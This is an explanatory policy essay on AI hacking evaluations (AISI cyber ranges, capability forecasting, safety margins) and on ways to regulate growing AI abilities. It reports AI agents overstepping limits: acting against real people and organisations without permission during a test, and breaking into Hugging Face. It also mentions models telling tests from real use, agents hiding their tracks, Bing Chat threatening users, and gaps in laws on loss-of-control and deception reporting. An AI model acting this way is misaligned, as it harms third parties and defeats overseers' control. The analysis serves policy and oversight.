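An evaluator in April could safely have predicted that models would soon complete The Last Ones more often. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached its token limit, and within about a month a newer version of the model completed twice as many full attacks. The evaluator could also reasonably have guessed that other developers would soon catch up, as Anthropic expected. GPT-5.5 completed the network within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic, attributed such skills to general improvements in AI.

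It was harder to predict when a model would break into a well-defended network. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Someone who extrapolated from the 20 hours of The Last Ones would have expected models to complete attacks that take an expert about 37 hours at the slower rate, or 56 at the faster one, by mid-November 2026, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

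That would have been a reasonable forecast of growth, but no formula converts hours of work into strength of defences. The trend also came from short, separate tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already far exceeded both rates on those tasks, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview also scored above the trend on Epoch AI's separate index.

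The people who built Zero Energy also misjudged the timing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in December that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". But they had been right about the direction. In April AISI warned that networks without defences would soon be so easy that results on them would no longer distinguish the best models, and it began building harder ones.

A careful evaluator in April could therefore have said that a model would quite possibly break into a hardened network within a year, and that nobody should rely on it taking longer. The evaluator could have named November only by luck, but the forecast would still have been useful, because a company can start strengthening its network without knowing which month it must finish by.

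### From a simulated network to real harm

Real companies have staff and software that look for intruders. In AISI's networks, a model wasn't penalised for setting off an alarm, so it didn't need to hide its activity. A median run of 15 hours might give a good security team time to notice and stop the attack, although many attacks happen at night or at organisations with no such team. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which would show how much the models' success depends on the absence of those defences.

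OpenAI's standard illustrates how hard it is to infer real-world ability from a test. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule this out. AISI later said its results supported the rating for both models. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second part of the definition but provides little evidence for the first, since it is one simulated company rather than many real critical systems.

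Harm also requires somebody who wants to cause it and can get hold of the model. Access depends partly on time. AISI found that two recent models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anybody who has the weights can train the safeguards away. An attempt at one of the networks using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautions that this four-to-seven-month gap doesn't predict when open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

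Thorough elicitation is itself risky because it means giving a capable model tools and time without safeguards. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking test, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. An evaluator who cannot contain a model may have to accept a less complete test.

### What a test report should state

A score means little unless readers know how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities. Evaluators should report the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools, any further training, whether safeguards were on, and whether the score was still rising when the test ended. These details let readers distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens.

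The report should then list the improvements that nobody tested. For example, the evaluators may have had no time for task-specific training, or may have run only one copy of a model that a customer could run in teams of twenty. They don't have to predict the effect of each improvement, but a policymaker who sees a long list will know to treat the score as a low estimate.

Evaluators then need a safety margin, the distance between the measured ability and the level that would cause concern. It has to cover errors in the test and growth before the next one. Suppose a government wants extra safeguards once models can reliably complete hacking tasks that would take an expert 40 hours, and it tests models every six months. If the length of task they can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 2.4-fold between tests. AISI found that the trend for recent models was about 60 per cent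 steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens, and at that rate task length would grow about 4.1-fold. The government should therefore act when measured task length reaches somewhere between 10 and 17 hours.

The same figures can be used to estimate when a result will be too old to rely on without a new test. Starting from the 14 hours that AISI measured with a high limit, the best models would reach 40 hours in about seven months at the slower rate, or four and a half at the faster one. Starting from the two hours measured with a low limit, they would take about 20 months at the slower rate. A weak test therefore makes a model look less able and the reassurance seem to last much longer than it should. These dates are rough, because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, so even the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI also does not treat its trend as a prediction.

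A wide margin can delay useful products because of growth that never happens. The alternative is to test often. If the government in the example tested every two months, task length would grow only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold between tests, and it could wait until a test showed 25 to 30 hours before acting.

Some events should make a test result expire early. In October 2024, AISI listed changes that call for new tests, including new tools such as web search, training for a particular field, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and outside discoveries about how to get more capability from a model or bypass its safeguards.

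How long a finding stays true also depends on how broad it is. It will always be true that GPT-5.6 Sol did not break into Zero Energy with the tools it had in the test. The claim that it cannot break into such a network holds only until somebody finds a better way to use the model. The claim that no AI model can do so was out of date as soon as OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, about three months after GPT-5.6 was its latest model.

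## How policymakers can write rules for abilities that may grow

In April 2026 an evaluator could reasonably have warned that an AI model might break into a hardened company network within a year. A legislator who took the warning seriously could have tried to restrict the ability itself, for instance by requiring a licence to train such models. Or the legislator could have left development mostly alone, regulated how people use the models, and helped companies defend their networks. People often disagree about which approach to take even when they agree on what a model can do.

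### The case for regulating deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for the second approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people put it to use, and that adoption is much slower than progress in the laboratory.

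Adoption is slow partly because organisations have to change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. Safety concerns also slow adoption. A tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already noticed.

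If harm depends on how people use a new model, policymakers can intervene at many points before anyone is hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, so it will either refuse honest customers or help criminals. Email filters and browsers that block malicious sites work better, whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means using licences, export controls or bans on open models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread. They also think it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that a single leak or flaw could do great damage.

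Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion is open to challenge. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that adoption had been faster than for the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use a product. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the argument is still a good one about the economy. It is weaker about misuse, because a person who wants to break into computers doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

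*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. People who disagree about this could still favour many of the same policies, such as better network defences, which are useful in either case.

### What the break-ins of 2026 changed

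In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis to say that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

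They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in AI control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it misbehaves. They still think dangers will become visible gradually, and they point out that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

This revision matters a great deal for lawmakers, because a rule that takes effect when a product reaches customers would not have covered the break-in. The incident also supports part of the original thesis, since the agents could do damage only because they had found a route to the internet. The claim that dangers appear gradually is harder to assess, because it rests on incidents that somebody noticed, and those would not include any caused by an agent that hid its actions well.

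### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, with the added difficulty that some models can now tell a test from real use, so testing before release may miss a dangerous ability.

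Many politicians and researchers demand strong evidence before they accept strict rules. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 in 2024, he said policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That standard is reasonable because the burdens of a strict rule begin at once, and a government will struggle to justify restrictions to people who don't believe the forecast behind them.

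*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it favours inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A record of success can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the disaster on its tenth launch in 1986.

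Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. This is a fair warning about motives, especially since they found that five of the seventeen signatories of one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed ties to AI companies. But tobacco companies disputed deaths that doctors had already counted, whereas nobody had documented the mass casualties that worried the sponsors of SB 1047.

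Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process rules govern how developers do their work, as a requirement to print nutritional information does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one by February 2025, a national AI institute.

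Narayanan and Kapoor also support reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, and the two camps disagree mainly about mandatory limits on training or releasing a model. Process rules do burden developers, though. Registering a model takes an afternoon, but an outside assessment can occupy engineers for weeks and expose trade secrets.

### Preparing to regulate before deciding how

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose putting off the disagreement about strict limits. They assume that AI might, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but that nobody knows how. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while acquiring the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later. This preparation can't wait, they argue, because it takes years to recruit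 experts and set up secure ways of testing models.

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is its budget, since governments would spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation as long as it did not hold back innovation. They note that even Britain, which gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding its American counterpart receives, spends far less than they think rational. They reason that a 5 per cent chance of improving such a huge transition would justify the money many times over. This argument depends heavily on their opening assumption. It would also justify nearly any project that somebody could connect to AI, so it does little to help a finance minister choose between projects.

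One objection is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't rule out abuse, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator to a panicking one. The events of June 2026 support him, since the Commerce Department had the power to shut down Fable 5 but no strong testing programme for judging whether it should.

A reader of Bullock's essay raised an objection that is harder to answer, that a government must eventually decide when to use the options it has preserved. Another reader noted that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, at will. Even a well-informed agency may do nothing, or act for political reasons. People who favour strict limits object that preparation is of little use if the first serious accident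 can't be undone.

### An invented example

The choice between acting early and waiting can be put in numbers, all of which are invented here. Suppose an early rule costs 10. If the government waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will grow in a harmful way. In 40 per cent of those cases the government notices in time to adopt the same rule for 10. In the other 60 per cent it is too late, and correcting the problem costs 100. The expected cost of waiting is:

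*0.2 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10) = 12.8*

Acting early costs 10, while waiting costs an average of 64 if harmful growth occurs. The two choices therefore have the same expected cost when the chance of such growth is 10/64, or about 15.6 per cent. Below that, waiting has the lower expected cost.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
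|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12.8 | Acting early |
| Chance of harmful growth is 10 per cent | 10 | 6.4 | Waiting |
| Late correction costs 70 | 10 | 9.2 | Waiting |
| Late correction costs 1,000 | 10 | 120.8 | Acting early |
| Early rule also blocks benefits worth 5 if growth would have been harmless | 14 | 12.8 | Waiting |
| Early rule fails in a quarter of the cases where it is needed | 15 | 12.8 | Waiting |

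The last two rows cover possibilities that the simple version leaves out and that advocates of early action tend to forget. A rule adopted in ignorance may prevent something useful, or it may not work when the harmful growth arrives. If it doesn't work, the government bears the burden of both the rule and the late correction.

Winter and Bullock's proposal amounts to a third choice. Suppose the government spends 2 on monitoring, which raises its chance of noticing a problem in time from 40 to 80 per cent. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.2 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 7.6, which is less than that of either acting early or waiting without monitoring. But monitoring at that price is better than the early rule only if it raises the chance above two-thirds, and noticing a problem helps only if somebody then acts.

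Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this whole exercise. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong reason not to treat the 20 per cent as a measurement. The break-even figure is more useful, because a committee can ask whether the chance is clearly above or below 15.6 per cent without agreeing on an exact probability. But if its members' estimates range from 1 to 50 per cent, this comparison won't settle the matter.

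The example also leaves out the fact that the company paying for a rule is rarely the one that suffers the harm, and it applies only if money can correct a mistake. Once something like a mirror bacterium has spread into the wild, it may be impossible to correct the mistake, however much is spent.

### Rules based on function

A law needs wording that will still fit the technology in ten years. Congress got this wrong in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which made manufacturers of digital music recorders pay royalties and limit how many copies their machines could make. Winter and Bullock write that the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, was not a recorder under the Act, because it copied songs from a computer's hard drive and the Act didn't cover ordinary computers.

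A rule based on function would have applied to copying music on any machine, much as the *Kyllo* rule applies to any uncommon sensor that reveals the inside of a home. But a rule based on function can cover far too much. A law on everything that copies music would include every office computer. Its drafters would then have to list exempt devices, and that list would go out of date just as a list of regulated devices does.

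### Fresh approval for new uses

Function creep happens through small changes that nobody votes on, so some American cities now require a vote. Oakland, California, passed an ordinance in 2018 that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, use it for a purpose or in a place the council hasn't approved, or agree to share its data with an outside body.

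San Diego's experience shows why this might be useful. In 2016 the city approved sensors for more than 3,000 streetlights to save energy and count traffic. The sensors included cameras, and in 2018 police began using the video in criminal investigations. Most residents found out the following year. After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020, and in 2022 the council adopted an ordinance similar to Oakland's.

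San Diego then had trouble applying this method because city departments already had several hundred technologies that might need review. The council had to extend the deadline and narrow the ordinance. A council that tries to review everything will probably review most of it badly, so it could reserve full hearings for changes that add people, purposes or data links, and approve routine replacements together. An ordinance also binds only the city that passes it. If Oakland agrees to share number-plate records, it can't vote each time an officer elsewhere finds a new reason to search them.

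Some cities have gone further and banned government agencies from using facial recognition at all (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). A ban is easier to check than a promise to seek approval, but it gives up any help the technology could give in finding missing people or dangerous suspects.

### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again. Congress attached such dates to parts of the Patriot Act, which it passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001. One of those parts, Section 215, let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006 the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls.

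Congress renewed the section several times while the public, and many of its own members, did not know about this use. The expiry date made a difference only after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in 2013. When the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The section lapsed in 2020.

An expiry date guarantees a vote, but legislators also need to know what has changed since the last one. A law could require an independent account of how officials have used a power, published some months before the vote. Companies may hesitate to invest under rules that could disappear in three years. Regulators can also revise rules without expiry dates, as the NIH did when it relaxed its gene-splicing guidelines.

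### Thresholds with responses agreed in advance

An if-then commitment names a level of ability and says what will happen if a model reaches it. AI companies have written many of these into their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues describe one under which a developer adds security, access limits and live monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had reached such a level. Such commitments let people agree on the response while the danger is still hypothetical, before a finished product and a launch date make agreement harder.

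The weakness of these commitments is that the company usually writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised outside audits, and that a study of earlier voluntary promises found companies had kept them unevenly. Under the version of OpenAI's framework they describe, the company will halt development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a specified standard. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached that level for hacking. The release did not necessarily break the commitment, since adequate safeguards could have been in place, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were adequate. Testers may also miss that a model has crossed a threshold if they fail to draw out its full abilities.

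Governments can put thresholds into law, as the EU did with its presumption about training compute. Winter and Bullock recommend leaving the exact figure to an agency that can update it. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. That amount excludes earlier research and failed attempts, but even with a generous allowance for those, the threshold would have looked doubtful, and changing it would have taken a new act. An agency could have changed it faster, but with less democratic control.

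*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), suggests matching the response to how fast a harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. For frequent, fast-moving harms such as fraud, it would put prompt containment first. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to undo, it recommends tests and thresholds before deployment and a way to shut the system down. This gives more guidance than a single scale of risk, because a moderate chance of irreversible harm and a certainty of small harms call for action at different times.

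### Disclosure duties in three American states

Disclosure has the widest support of these instruments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points of agreement among researchers worldwide, recommends that governments set up reporting by the leading developers. Casper and colleagues add that records change behaviour if courts and the public can see them, because a company that has written down a danger will find it hard to explain why it did nothing. Without a legal duty to keep such records, companies have an incentive not to, and lawyers commonly advise them to be careful about putting risks in writing.

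Congress has passed no general law of this kind, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's figure and about thirty times the number used to train DeepSeek's V3. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about each model they release.

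New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also targets large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. The audits could partly solve the problem of companies judging themselves.

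A revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train the world's most capable model without facing California's most extensive requirements. The compute test becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

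California's law expressly covers models that only a developer's own staff use. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using these models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. The EU's AI Act is less clear about such models. New York and Illinois followed California's general approach, so their laws probably cover internal use similarly, but neither law has taken effect yet and nobody has tested this interpretation.

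Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research note that California's law counts loss of control among the incidents that AI developers must report. But it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anybody might fall outside both categories.

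Winter and Bullock find a similar gap in SB 53's whistleblower protection, which covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who found a danger would have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Releasing a model like Mythos Preview without warning would probably not have been illegal, so that engineer might have had no protection for reporting a plan to do it.

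### Questions to ask before approving a pilot

Stix and colleagues suggest looking at three things that an organisation can control even if it doesn't fully understand an AI system: where the system will work, what tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same approach works for cameras and databases. Before approving a pilot, officials could ask:

- Which databases, devices or other agencies could this system connect to, and who would have to approve each connection?
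- What can the supplier change during the pilot without asking, such as the underlying model or a matching threshold?
- Which permissions does the task really need, and how quickly can staff withdraw them?
- How hard did the evaluators try to draw out the system's abilities, and when will their result be too old to rely on?
- What is the smallest harm or benefit that a pilot of this size could detect?
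- What result would end the pilot, and does the person who decides have a stake in its success?
- What number of users, new purpose or level of ability will require a fresh vote, and does the system stop if the vote never takes place?
- What would it cost to switch the system off after three years, once other services have come to depend on it?
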